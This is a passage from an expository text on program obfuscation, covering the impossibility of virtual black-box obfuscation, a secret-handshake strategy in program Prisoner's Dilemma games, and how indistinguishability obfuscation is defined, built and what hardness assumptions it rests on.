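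Block's version for circuits is shorter because it uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the key, so the reader can evaluate the gates without Tester's help. According to Barak, nobody had a plausible construction of such encryption until Craig Gentry's in 2009, so the original proof had to build that help into the program.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the impossibility depends heavily on programs being able to take their own descriptions as input. Barak and colleagues imagine an outside service that stores circuits, gives out a random-looking codeword for each, and runs the corresponding circuit for anyone who presents the codeword. They show that VBB obfuscation is possible with such a service if a circuit's requests to it can't be longer than the circuit's own description, which prevents any circuit from asking the service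 to run its own codeword. The impossibility returns once circuits can make long enough requests.

### What the proof assumes

The proof for programs with unlimited input length needs no unproved assumption. The proof for circuits needs encryption and a pseudorandom function, which is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Cryptographers can build both from any one-way function, so if one-way functions exist, no VBB obfuscator works for all circuits.

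Barak and colleagues show that, for efficient obfuscators, the result doesn't require assuming that one-way functions exist. Their proof uses a circuit that outputs a secret bit b on a secret input α and 0 on every other input. The obfuscated text is a function of α, b and the obfuscator's random choices r, and this function is easy to compute if the obfuscator is efficient. The text determines b, since it still describes a circuit that outputs b on α. But queries can't reveal b, so by the VBB property no efficient algorithm can find b from the text, and therefore none can invert the function. This makes it a one-way function, and the theorem shows that no VBB obfuscator can exist if one-way functions do.

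The assumption that one-way functions exist is still needed to rule out obfuscators with unlimited running time. If one-way functions don't exist, most of modern cryptography is impossible too, so this gap is little help to anyone who wants to hide a program.

A modified construction reveals much more than one bit. Barak and colleagues add a second lock that, on input α, outputs a full description of Tester and a further random secret. A reader with any working version of the program first recovers α, then uses it to open both locks and reconstruct the original source exactly. Someone who can only query the program can't distinguish the further secret from a fresh random string, even when shown the secret.

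### Obfuscators that make mistakes, and simpler circuits

Barak and colleagues show that general obfuscation remains impossible even if the obfuscated program may make occasional mistakes. Their result covers obfuscators that, for each input, preserve the right answer with high probability over their own random choices.

The first proof didn't cover this case, because the reader's queries to Tester depend on how the obfuscator has laid out Lock's gates, so an obfuscator could predict those queries and corrupt exactly those answers. In the repaired construction, the reader uses a fresh random encryption of the same bits for each query, which makes the query unpredictable. The obfuscator's layout can then influence only the two underlying bits and the gate type, which leaves 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations. If the obfuscator corrupts a share ε of answers, any one of these queries therefore goes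 wrong with probability at most 64ε.

This left open a looser standard, under which the obfuscated program need only agree with the original on most random inputs. This standard is useless for the password program, because a program that always defects would meet it, but it might have made obfuscation possible for other programs. Bitansky and Paneth (2012), in *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography*, show that obfuscation is still impossible in general under this standard. They construct functions whose secrets can be recovered from any program that agrees with them on slightly more than half of all inputs. Their proof relies on a stronger assumption than one-way functions: that there are trapdoor permutations, which are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key.

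Restricting obfuscation to simple circuits doesn't help much either. Barak and colleagues show that, if factoring is hard, their counterexample fits into constant-depth circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether enough of its inputs are 1, and constant depth means that no path from input to output passes through more than a fixed number of gates, however long the input is. The counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, so a class of circuits too simple to contain it would also exclude much of cryptography.

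The same technique defeats some proposed uses of obfuscation. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested making public-key encryption by scrambling a program that encrypts with a secret key. Barak and colleagues construct secure encryption schemes for which this always fails, because anyone with a working encryption program can extract the key. They do the same for digital signatures. A player who gives an agent an obfuscated program for signing contracts therefore can't assume that a secure signature scheme will protect the key.

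### An opponent who already knows something

A negotiating partner may hold other programs from the same owner, or remember earlier deals. Goldwasser and Kalai (2005), in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, give the example of Alice, who wants her assistant Bob to handle some of her encrypted mail. She gives him an obfuscated program that decrypts only messages with the subject line "travel". A month later she gives him another for messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, and the basic VBB definition gives no guarantee about what Bob can learn by combining them.

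Goldwasser and Kalai therefore give the reader and the simulator the same extra information and require the simulator to do as well as the reader. The information may depend on the particular program, as in Alice's case, or be independent of it, meaning that it was fixed before the owner chose the program at random. Under this stricter definition, the functions that can't be hidden include many that nobody designed to resist obfuscation.

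The argument applies to functions with high pseudo-entropy. Such a function has a list of inputs whose outputs appear, to any efficient observer, to contain a lot of randomness. Pseudorandom functions have this property, as do secure encryption algorithms that generate their random choices with a pseudorandom function.

Suppose the obfuscated program is 1,000,000 bits long and the list contains 10,000 inputs, each with a 128-bit output, for a total of 1,280,000 output bits. If the outputs were truly random, the chance that any program of at most 1,000,000 bits could reproduce them all would be below 2^−279,999. The obfuscated program is one that does. Someone who can only query it can collect all 10,000 outputs but can't efficiently find a program that short that produces them, because finding one would distinguish the outputs from random ones.

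The extra information turns this difference into a leak. In the dependent case, the extra information is a second program that releases a secret bit only to someone who supplies a short program with the right outputs. This works only if the second program hides the bit, so Goldwasser and Kalai could prove only that either programs like the second one cannot be obfuscated, or no function with high pseudo-entropy can be, or both. In the independent case, their result is unconditional but covers only functions that give their output to people who can solve an accompanying puzzle.

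Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, extend both impossibility results to every family of functions with high enough pseudo-entropy, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Barak and colleagues proposed this weaker kind of obfuscation alongside their impossibility proof.

In the independent case, the extra information is an obfuscated program K, which takes another program as input, runs it on the fixed list of inputs, and applies a pseudorandom function to the results. A reader of the other program's obfuscated code can give that code to K and see the output. Someone who can only query the program may know all its outputs on the list, but K accepts only a program, and they have no short program to give it.

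K would be an ordinary entrant in a program game, since it tests its opponent and responds to the results. But the leak is milder than the one in Barak and colleagues' proof. The reader learns how K responds to the hidden program, which isn't the same as learning that program's key. In the dependent case, the reader can learn any secret bit, but only with help from a program whose author already knew that bit. These results show that the VBB guarantee fails for ordinary cryptographic functions, but not that an opponent could usually steal their keys.

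Bitansky and colleagues also give a reason to care about the stricter definition. The basic definition requires that a simulator exist for every reader, but not that there be a way to find it, so someone could break an obfuscated program in practice without anyone learning how to do the same from queries. A stronger definition would require a single simulator that works for any reader, given the reader's code. They prove that this is equivalent to security with extra information, so it is impossible for the same functions.

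### A secret handshake in a program game

Running a program on its own text would be strange in most software, but it is routine in a program game, because when two players submit the same program, each copy receives its own text as input. The proof therefore carries over easily to program games, except that a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma can output only "cooperate" or "defect", so it must reveal a long secret one bit at a time, cooperating for 1 and defecting for 0.

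Suppose some players want their programs to recognise one another by a secret challenge and response. They agree on two random 128-bit strings, the challenge α and the response β, and each submits the following program, HandshakeBot:

If the opponent's text is α followed by a number i from 1 to 128, the program cooperates if the i-th bit of β is 1 and defects if it is 0. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program on each of those 128 texts, then cooperates if the opponent's actions spell out β and defects if they don't.

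Two HandshakeBots cooperate, because each gives the other the right response. They still cooperate if the players obfuscate their copies separately and the texts look nothing alike. Two CliqueBots would not cooperate in that case, because each requires the other's text to match its own exactly.

To an outsider who can only query it, HandshakeBot looks like a program that always defects. As in Block's version, even a trillion queries would almost certainly not get it to cooperate once. The outsider will conclude that defecting is the best reply and earn a payoff of 1.

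An outsider who gets the obfuscated text in advance can do much better. Running the text on itself produces cooperation, which distinguishes HandshakeBot from a program that always defects. The outsider can then extract the secrets. To find the first bit of α, they write a program that contains HandshakeBot's text, does whatever HandshakeBot would do on any input whose first bit is 1, and defects on all other inputs. They then run HandshakeBot on this program. If α begins with 1, HandshakeBot cooperates because the program gives the correct response. If α begins with 0, the program defects, so HandshakeBot defects in return.

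Repeating this for each position takes 128 runs and reveals the whole of α. Another 128 runs, one for each text consisting of α and a number, reveal β. The outsider can now submit a program that answers the challenge correctly and defects in the real game, so the outsider earns 5 and HandshakeBot's owner gets 0.

No obfuscator can stop this, because every step uses the text only by running it. HandshakeBot's owner could make the time limit on the trial runs too short for programs containing an obfuscated copy to finish, but HandshakeBot might then also fail to recognise its friends' obfuscated copies.

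If the outsider's program first sees HandshakeBot's text during play, it can work out α and β, but too late to stop HandshakeBot from defecting. HandshakeBot runs the program separately on the challenge texts, and in those runs the program has only the challenge to work from.

Keeping HandshakeBot on a private server and allowing only queries would protect the secrets, provided the trial runs have no access to the outside world. If a submitted program could contact the server while HandshakeBot was testing it, the program could forward the challenge and return the server's response, so the outsider could run the whole attack without having HandshakeBot's code.

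HandshakeBot is also vulnerable to anyone who knows α and β, since they can pass the test and defect. A pair of HandshakeBots therefore isn't a program equilibrium. The secrets protect HandshakeBot only against outsiders, from whom an obfuscator was supposed to hide them.

### Is the counterexample contrived?

Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived. Few programmers would write a function that reveals its secrets when run on its own code. A player also chooses which program to obfuscate and can avoid one that is known to be impossible to hide. These are reasonable objections to taking the theorem to mean that no program can be obfuscated.

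The objection that the counterexample is contrived has less force in program games, where programs normally test their opponents' behaviour. HandshakeBot contains nothing designed to defeat obfuscation. Its weakness comes from having both a secret test and the ability to pass it, which programs need if they are to recognise one another by a secret response.

Cryptographers have also found a use for functions that can't be obfuscated. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A cheating prover can reset some verifiers, such as smart cards, and try again. In *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique*, Bitansky and Paneth design a protocol for such verifiers. The verifier chooses an unobfuscatable function, and anyone who learned the function's key could cheat. Resetting the verifier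 lets the prover query the function more times, but queries don't reveal the key.

The proof that the verifier learns nothing requires a simulator that can imitate the whole conversation without knowing why the statement is true. The simulator has the verifier's code and can extract the key from it. The protocol works because someone with the code can do more than someone who can only send queries, so the difference that the theorem exploits isn't just a flaw in the definition of obfuscation.

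### What remains possible for particular strategies

The theorem rules out a single obfuscator that gives VBB security to every program, but not obfuscators that work for a narrower class. For some strategies in a program game, it is already clear whether VBB obfuscation is possible.

Programs that always cooperate, always defect or accept any offer above a fixed price can be learned from queries, so their owners can get virtual black-box (VBB) security without cryptography by publishing a version rebuilt from those queries.

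The password program and CliqueBot also escape the self-feeding attack. An obfuscated CliqueBot defects when run on its own new text, because it still cooperates only with the original text. HandshakeBot does not escape, because it checks what its opponent does, which an obfuscator has to preserve. Under suitable assumptions, cryptographers can hide programs that respond to a single secret input.

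HandshakeBot runs its opponent on a secret input and rewards a response that HandshakeBot itself would give. No obfuscator can hide such a strategy's secret from someone who has its code in advance.

Many strategies fall into none of these groups. A negotiating program might combine a hidden cost, a model of the other side and several rules for making concessions. Bitansky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the boundary between programs that VBB obfuscation can and can't protect was still poorly understood. A player can check whether a program would pass its own secret test, and should rewrite it if it would. But a program's failure to pass that test doesn't prove that an obfuscator can hide it.

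## What indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker kind of obfuscation, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their impossibility proof doesn't rule out. It only has to make programs that do the same thing look the same once obfuscated.

### The definition

An indistinguishability obfuscator O must meet the same conditions on behaviour and size as a VBB obfuscator. Only the secrecy condition changes. For every efficient algorithm A, there must be a negligible function ε such that, for any two functionally equivalent circuits P and Q of the same size k,

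> | Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(Q)) = 1] | ≤ ε(k).

Cryptographers often describe this as a game. The reader writes two equivalent circuits of equal size and gives both to the owner. The owner tosses a coin to choose one, obfuscates it and returns the result, and the reader has to say which circuit it came from. The obfuscation is secure if no efficient reader can be right noticeably more than half the time, even though the reader wrote both circuits and knows every key and constant in them.

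Extra information therefore does little harm here, although it caused serious problems for VBB obfuscation. If a reader holds ten obfuscated programs from one owner, the owner could swap them one at a time for equivalent programs of the same size. Each swap changes the reader's behaviour by a negligible amount, and so do all ten together.

Any VBB obfuscator is also an indistinguishability obfuscator. P and Q answer every query identically, so a simulator that can only make queries behaves the same way with both. Any reader that the simulator matches must therefore also behave the same way with both.

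The circuits must be the same size because a larger circuit may produce a longer obfuscated program, and the length alone could then reveal which circuit was obfuscated. An owner can prevent this by padding the smaller circuit with gates that never affect the output. For example, to hide whether a program had 40,000 gates or 46,000, the owner pads the 40,000-gate version to 46,000 before obfuscating it.

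This definition is harder to meet than it may seem. Barak gives the example of a subroutine that checks whether an even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If every such number is, as Goldbach's conjecture states, then an obfuscated copy of this subroutine must look just like an obfuscated copy of one that always returns "yes" without checking.

### Why the impossibility proof doesn't apply

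The impossibility proof compares a reader who holds Lock with one who holds Zero. These programs give different outputs on the secret input α, so iO doesn't require their obfuscated versions to be indistinguishable. CliqueBot and its harmless-looking rewording also give different outputs, because each cooperates only with its own text, so iO doesn't require it for them either.

HandshakeBot does not rule out iO either. An outsider can extract its secrets from any working version, so two versions with the same secrets leak the same information, which is all iO requires.

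Barak and colleagues' modified construction gives up its whole source code, but this is consistent with the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation. The recovery procedure returns the same standard text for every program that computes the same function, so a reader who recovers the source still cannot tell which of two equivalent programs the owner started from. If the owner had started from a rewritten version with extra gates, the procedure would return the standard text without them.

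### The first circuit in alphabetical order

Barak and colleagues also show that an indistinguishability obfuscator exists if its running time is unlimited. Given a circuit, it goes through all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order of their descriptions and outputs the first one that computes the same function. It therefore gives the same output for any two equivalent circuits of equal size, so even a reader with unlimited computing power can't tell which one went in. The method is far too slow to use, since a circuit with 128 input bits has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs and comparing it with even one candidate could require trying them all.

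The obfuscator would become efficient if P equalled NP, meaning that whenever an efficient algorithm can check a proposed answer to a problem, some efficient algorithm can also find one. Running two circuits on an input shows whether they differ on it. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could therefore find an input on which they differ or establish that there isn't one, and so decide whether the circuits are equivalent. Since a proposed equivalent circuit could then be checked efficiently, the same reasoning gives an efficient algorithm for telling whether any equivalent circuit has a description starting with a given string of bits. The obfuscator could use this algorithm to write its output one bit at a time, choosing 0 whenever some equivalent circuit's description continues that way and 1 otherwise.

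This obfuscator uses no cryptography. If P = NP, almost all cryptographic tools, including one-way functions, would be impossible. The lecture notes *Program Obfuscation* point out that iO is unusual because it would still exist.

The obfuscator would satisfy the definition without hiding the password in the password program. If P = NP, a reader could find the password from any version of the program, because an input that makes the program cooperate is easy to check and therefore easy to find.

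Most researchers expect P and NP to differ. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, an algebraic analogue that had been considered a warm-up to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. There were only rumours about P versus NP itself by the end of that month (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*).

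If P and NP do differ, in a slightly stronger sense, iO provides one-way functions. *Program Obfuscation* constructs one from a circuit with s gates that always outputs 0, defining f(r) as the result of obfuscating that circuit with random choices r. Anyone who could invert f could find out whether any other circuit with s gates ever outputs 1, by obfuscating that circuit and trying to invert the result.

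- If the circuit never outputs 1, its obfuscated text looks just like that of the always-0 circuit, so the inversion succeeds about as often as it normally does.
- If the circuit outputs 1 on some input, the inversion must fail, because no choice of r can turn the always-0 circuit into one that sometimes outputs 1.

Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is as hard as any problem in NP. If no efficient algorithm can do it, f is a one-way function.

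### As good as any other obfuscator

Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that equivalent programs look alike once obfuscated. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved in 2007 that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is also a "best possible" one, meaning that whatever a reader can learn from its output, they could also have learned from any equivalent program of the same size.

Suppose the owner obfuscates a circuit P, and some reader learns something from the result O(P). Let Q be the most secretive equivalent circuit of the same size that anyone could ever write. The proof takes three steps:

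1. P and Q are equivalent and equal in size, so O(P) and O(Q) look the same to any efficient reader.
2. The reader's method therefore works about equally well on O(Q).
3. Anyone who has Q can run the obfuscator on it to get O(Q), then apply the reader's method.

If the method recovers a secret bit from O(P) with probability 0.9, someone who has only Q can recover it with the same probability, up to a negligible difference, so Q already reveals the secret.

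The last step works only if the obfuscator is efficient. If P and NP differ, the slow alphabetical method does not have this guarantee, and the first circuit in the list might reveal a password that a better-written program would have hidden.

Here the reader's findings can be any length, not just the single bit the VBB definition allows, because someone who has Q already has a working program.

A version that hides more may need more gates than the original, so the owner may need to pad the program before obfuscating it. Suppose the program has 2,000 gates and the best way of disguising it would take 50,000. Obfuscating the 2,000-gate program guarantees only that the result hides as much as other 2,000-gate versions. If the owner first pads it to 50,000 gates, the guarantee covers every equivalent program up to that size, including ones that nobody has written. The owner needs to know only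 how large the best version might be.

This helps when nobody knows whether VBB obfuscation is possible for a program, because a player with an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator doesn't need to know. The obfuscated program is as safe as a black box if any version of the program within the padded size is, but it leaks if every version does. The player may never find out which is true.

### The same actions for different reasons

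In a program game, two programs are functionally equivalent if they choose the same action against every opponent, even if their logic differs. For example, two programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma might both begin with a trial that runs the opponent's program against a fixed program that always cooperates. If the trial takes more than a million steps, they count it as a defection.

- **Reciprocator** cooperates if the opponent cooperated in the trial, and otherwise defects.
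- **Accountant** works out what the always-cooperating program would have earned in the trial. It cooperates if this is at least 2, the lowest payoff its owner considers acceptable, and otherwise defects.

If the opponent cooperates in the trial, the always-cooperating program earns 3, so Accountant cooperates. If the opponent defects, the always-cooperating program earns 0, so Accountant defects. Reciprocator makes the same choice as Accountant in both cases. Once their owner pads the two programs to equal size and obfuscates one, an opponent who has the original text of both can't tell which one they are facing.

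The opponent also can't discover whether Accountant's owner chose a minimum of 1, 2 or 3. All three produce the same actions, so iO hides which one the owner chose. iO wouldn't hide a minimum of 4, because that would make the program defect against everyone, and an opponent could notice this by running it against a program that always cooperates.

The opponent loses nothing in this game by not knowing the number, because any program they submit will face the same action from Reciprocator as from Accountant. A program that cooperates in the trial and defects in the real game earns 5 against either. The owner may still have good reason to hide the number, because a minimum of 2 could determine what they would accept in a later game with different payoffs.

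iO can also hide an owner's reasoning when the program searches for proofs. Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a short proof that the opponent would cooperate in the trial. A more suspicious version also looks for a short proof that the opponent would defect, and defects if it finds one. Duclaux and colleagues assume that their proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. The extra search then never changes the outcome, so iO hides whether the owner chose the more suspicious version.

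A label that doesn't affect a program's behaviour can't be efficiently detected after obfuscation. If a group of allies marked their programs and an efficient procedure could still detect the mark, that procedure would distinguish an obfuscated marked program from an obfuscated unmarked one of the same size and behaviour, which iO rules out. Barak and colleagues use this argument to show that efficient iO is incompatible with even a weak kind of software watermarking when the watermark must leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

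### How iO can protect a key

A cryptographic key affects what a program does, so it is less obvious how iO could hide one. Barak describes the puzzle using a program that decrypts only certain emails. To show that iO protects the key, it seems necessary to find an equivalent program that doesn't reveal it. But anyone who had such a program could share that program instead of obfuscating the original.

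One solution is to use two keys. As before, Alice wants Bob to read only her messages about travel. Suppose everyone who writes to her encrypts each message twice, under two unrelated keys, and attaches a proof that both copies contain the same message. Bob's program checks the proof, decrypts one copy and displays the message if it is about travel. The program behaves the same way whichever key it contains, as long as false statements have no valid proofs.

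Bob can't learn the first key from a program that contains only the second. If he could extract the first key from an obfuscated program that does contain it, he would know which version he had, and iO rules that out. Without obfuscation, Alice couldn't safely hand over either version, since Bob could read one of her keys in it. Garg and colleagues used an argument of this kind in 2013 to build selective decryption from iO, although the full proof takes more steps.

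Sahai and Waters introduced a more general method, called punctured programming, in 2014. They used it to build public-key encryption the way Diffie and Hellman had suggested, by obfuscating a secret-key encryption program, though only for a secret-key scheme designed for the purpose.

The encryption program contains a secret key K for a pseudorandom function F, which here outputs a single bit. It also uses a generator G, which stretches a random 128-bit string into 256 bits that look random. To encrypt a one-bit message, the sender gives the program the message and a random 128-bit string r. The program computes t = G(r), flips the message if F(K, t) is 1, and outputs t and the result. The owner publishes an obfuscated copy so that anyone can encrypt. Only the owner, who knows K, is supposed to be able to compute F(K, t) from t and undo any flip.

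To prove that an eavesdropper can't read an encrypted message, Sahai and Waters imagine changing the situation in ways that the eavesdropper can't detect:

1. They replace t in the encrypted message with a truly random 256-bit string. The eavesdropper doesn't notice, because the outputs of G look random.
2. They replace K in the published program with a punctured key, which can compute F at every point except t. G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the random t is one of them with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The program therefore almost certainly never needs F(K, t), and the change doesn't affect its output on any input. By iO, the eavesdropper doesn't notice this either.
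3. The eavesdropper now has nothing that helps to predict F(K, t), which looks like a fresh coin toss even to someone with the punctured key. Flipping a message according to a secret coin toss hides it.

Since the eavesdropper couldn't detect any of the changes, they do no better against the real program, which contains all of K, than against the punctured one. The punctured program exists only in the proof, so the owner never has to find a harmless program to publish. This answers Barak's puzzle.

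Puncturing has to alter the key. As *Program Obfuscation* explains, adding a line that rejects the input t would leave K in the program's text, and K determines F(K, t). The standard solution places the function's values at the leaves of a binary tree. The key is at the root, and a generator like G produces the two values below each node from the value at that node.

With three-bit inputs, for example, the key punctured at 101 consists of the tree's values at 0, 11 and 100. The first yields the outputs for all four inputs that begin with 0, the second those for 110 and 111, and the third is the output for 100. The output for 101 remains hidden because nobody can efficiently work back up the tree. For 256-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of 256 such values.

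If a program needs the function's value at a punctured point, the proof can store that value in a table beside the punctured key, which again leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) uses this variant to show that an obfuscated program doesn't expose its master key.

### Secrets that every version reveals

iO promises nothing for a secret that every equivalent program reveals. If a program prints its owner's credit card number when given the input 0, as in one of Barak's examples, every obfuscated copy will do so too. The selling program's price and HandshakeBot's secrets are no safer, and no amount of padding changes that.

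To rely on iO to protect a particular secret, a player needs an argument like those for Alice's keys or for Sahai and Waters's encryption program. Those arguments work because the designers built the programs to support them, by including a second key or a puncturable function. There may be no such argument for a negotiating program with a hidden cost. Its owner would then know only that no other program of the same size and behaviour would have hidden the cost better.

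## How indistinguishability obfuscation is built, what it assumes and what it costs

Cryptographers can now construct indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and prove it secure by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has proved these assumptions, so when cryptographers say that iO exists, they mean that it follows from them. The constructions are also so slow that nobody has run one on a program of useful size.

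### The first candidate

Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate for general-purpose iO in 2013. Apon, Huang and colleagues implemented a version of it in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (2014). They explain the method using a program with a single AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both input bits are 1.

The obfuscator first turns the program into matrices. For example, a program that accepts only when both of its input bits are 1 has four states: the start, "the first bit was 1", rejection and acceptance. Each input bit has two 4 × 4 matrices, one for 0 and one for 1, which record how that value moves the program between states. To run the program, the user picks the matrix that matches each bit and multiplies the two. The top right entry of the product is 1 only if the bits lead from the start to acceptance.

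These matrices still reveal the program's logic, so the obfuscator disguises them with random matrices that cancel out. Instead of B₁ and B₂, it can use B₁R⁻¹ and RB₂, whose product is still B₁B₂. But some programs check the same bit twice, and a reader could then pick the matrix for 0 the first time and the matrix for 1 the second time, which no real input allows. To prevent this, the obfuscator hides every number using a graded encoding scheme, which lets anyone add and multiply the hidden numbers in permitted combinations and test whether the final result is zero.

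Apon and colleagues obfuscated a version of the password program with a 16-bit password. This took about 7 hours on a 32-core machine and produced a 31-gigabyte file. The obfuscated program took 3 hours to check a single password. Trying all 65,536 passwords on that machine would take about 22 years, but only because the program was so slow.

The zero test was the weak point, because attackers could use its results to recover the secrets of several encoding schemes. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) cites a dozen papers from the work to understand and break the assumptions behind iO. Every earlier construction needed a new assumption invented for the purpose.

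### Four assumptions

Jain and colleagues proved that iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits if four assumptions hold. Cryptographers had already used all four for purposes unrelated to obfuscation. In the table, p is a large prime and g is a fixed element of a group, which is a set of elements that can be multiplied together.

| Assumption | What should be infeasible | First stated |
|---|---|---|
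| SXDH | Given gˣ and gʸ, telling gˣʸ from a random element, in either of two groups linked by a "bilinear map" | 2005 |
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Telling the results of linear equations in secret numbers, each with a small error, from random numbers modulo p | 2005 |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields | The same, when few of the results contain errors but those errors can be any size | 2009, with roots in the 1950s |
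| Local pseudorandom generator | Telling the generator's output from random bits, although it is longer than the input and each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits | 2000 |

LWE and LPN both rely on errors to make linear equations hard to solve. Exact equations are easy to solve by adding and subtracting them until one unknown is left. When the equations contain errors, each addition combines the errors too, and they soon hide the answer.

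The theorem needs a strong form of these assumptions, called subexponential security, in which an attacker fails even with a running time of 2 to the power λᶜ, for some constant c above 0. This is because proofs of iO usually handle a program's inputs one at a time. A program with 64 input bits has 2⁶⁴ inputs, so the proof makes at least 2⁶⁴ small changes, and the attacker's chance of noticing each one must be well below 2⁻⁶⁴.

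Earlier work had shown how to build iO from SXDH, LWE, a local generator and one missing ingredient, a generator whose outputs need only one round of multiplication between secret values. Only one round is possible because the bilinear map can multiply hidden numbers once but not repeatedly. Ordinary local generators need several rounds.

Jain and colleagues found a way around this using LPN. They take an ordinary generator with seed σ and publish a matrix A and the list b = sA + e + σ, where s is a short list of secret numbers and e contains the errors. LPN implies that b looks random, so b hides σ. But b − sA equals σ + e, which matches σ wherever e is zero. The generator's output is therefore nearly a polynomial in s with public coefficients. Because s is short, the obfuscator can compute products of its entries beforehand and store them in the secret seed, which leaves only one round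 of multiplication.

The errors make some outputs wrong. If one position in 100 has an error and each output depends on five positions, about 5% of the outputs will be affected. The obfuscator calculates the corrections in advance and can store them in compressed form because so few outputs need them.

### From functional encryption to obfuscation

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, describes the standard way to build iO in *Obfuscation* (2026). Ethereum's foundation funds some of the work on making iO practical. The standard method, which dates from 2015 and 2016, needs two ingredients.

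In functional encryption, the holder of a decryption key for a function F can compute F(x) from an encryption of x, but learns nothing else about x. In Alice's email arrangement, for example, F returns a message if it is about travel and nothing otherwise.

The other ingredient is XiO, an obfuscator whose output is somewhat shorter than a full table of the program's outputs. The table is already a perfectly secure obfuscation, because it contains only the program's behaviour, but a program with n input bits needs 2ⁿ entries. XiO reduces this to, for example, 2^(0.9n) entries multiplied by a factor that depends on λ. The obfuscator may take as long to run as writing out the whole table, so it is only useful for programs with short inputs.

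The construction then has two stages.

1. **Shortening the encryption.** Assuming LWE, cryptographers can build functional encryption for functions with one bit of output, in which encrypting takes about the same time however large the function is. A function with a million output bits would need a million ciphertexts (encrypted messages). Instead, the sender writes a small program that produces ciphertext number i when given i, and obfuscates it with XiO. The table for this program is the full list of ciphertexts, so the XiO version is shorter than the list.
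2. **Building up the input.** The obfuscated program consists of one ciphertext, which contains the original circuit, and a series of decryption keys. The first key turns the ciphertext into two new ones, which add a 0 and a 1 to an initially empty input. A user who wants the output for 101 keeps the ciphertext for 1 and applies the second key, which gives ciphertexts for 10 and 11. They keep 10 and use the third key to reach 101. The last key then reveals the circuit's output on 101.

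The second stage, called bootstrapping, relies on the shorter ciphertexts from the first stage to keep ciphertext length from doubling with every input bit. Each key has to produce two ciphertexts for the next step, so if a ciphertext had to be as long as the output it leads to, a 64-bit input would multiply the length by 2⁶⁴.

The hard part for theorists has been building XiO. Buterin writes that most of the work since 2016 has gone into this, although some constructions, including that of Jain and colleagues, take another route. Bootstrapping is the main obstacle to running the result. In a talk on *Diamond iO*, Suegami (2025) points out that every decryption has to run the whole encryption algorithm inside it, once for each input bit.

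Buterin puts the running time of these schemes at over λ¹⁰. With λ = 100, that is more than 10²⁰ steps. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), he writes that the actual running time of one of them, if calculated, would be longer than the lifetime of the universe.

No known theorem requires iO to have this much overhead. In *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Lu, Mazor and colleagues prove that, for circuits with s gates and as many output bits as input bits, efficient iO must add a number of gates proportional to at least s/log s, unless efficient randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. For large circuits, s/log s is a small fraction of s, so the result allows schemes with far less overhead than today's.

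### Fewer assumptions, but not against quantum computers

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) later removed LWE from their list and replaced SXDH with a related assumption about bilinear maps. Ragavan's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* describes a scheme that also does without the local generator, using a version of LPN in which each equation involves only a few of the secret numbers.

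All these schemes still need bilinear maps, which a large quantum computer could break by recovering x from gˣ. An opponent can keep a copy of an obfuscated program now and attack it years later, when such a computer may exist. The risk is small for a player hiding a negotiating strategy for next week, but much greater for one whose program contains a key that must stay secret for 30 years.

*Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) confirms that nobody yet has a quantum-resistant construction based on well-founded assumptions. At a workshop in July 2026, the cryptographer Yuval Ishai said that researchers were fairly confident such obfuscation exists but "the jury's still out" (*A Decade in Cryptography Research*, 2026).

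### Hints that reveal too much

Most attempts to resist quantum attacks use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. LWE is a lattice problem, and no known quantum algorithm solves it efficiently. Building iO from LWE alone would be ideal, but nobody knows how.

*Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) explains the usual approach to building XiO. The obfuscator encrypts the program with homomorphic encryption, so the user can compute an encrypted table of the program's outputs. It also publishes a short hint that lets the user read the table.

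The hint has to open the table without exposing anything else. LWE can't guarantee this, because it doesn't cover attackers who have extra information. Each scheme therefore assumes that LWE stays hard even when the attacker has that scheme's hint. Hsieh and colleagues review what happened to these assumptions.

| Assumption | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circular security with leaked randomness | iO | Counterexample |
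| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | iO | Counterexample |
| Subspace flooding | iO | Attack |
| Private-coin evasive LWE | Obfuscating programs whose outputs look random | Counterexample |

An attack breaks the assumption directly, while a counterexample shows only that the assumption fails when its details are filled in a particular way. A scheme that fills them in differently may still be secure, but its designers can no longer rely on the general assumption. One affected paper was *Factoring and Pairings Are Not Necessary for IO* (2022), which relied on circular security with leaked randomness and had described its construction as the first provably secure one that might withstand quantum computers.

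In all of these failures except the contrived counterexamples, the attackers studied the hint itself, or what it revealed about the errors in the LWE equations, and barely needed the rest of the encrypted data.

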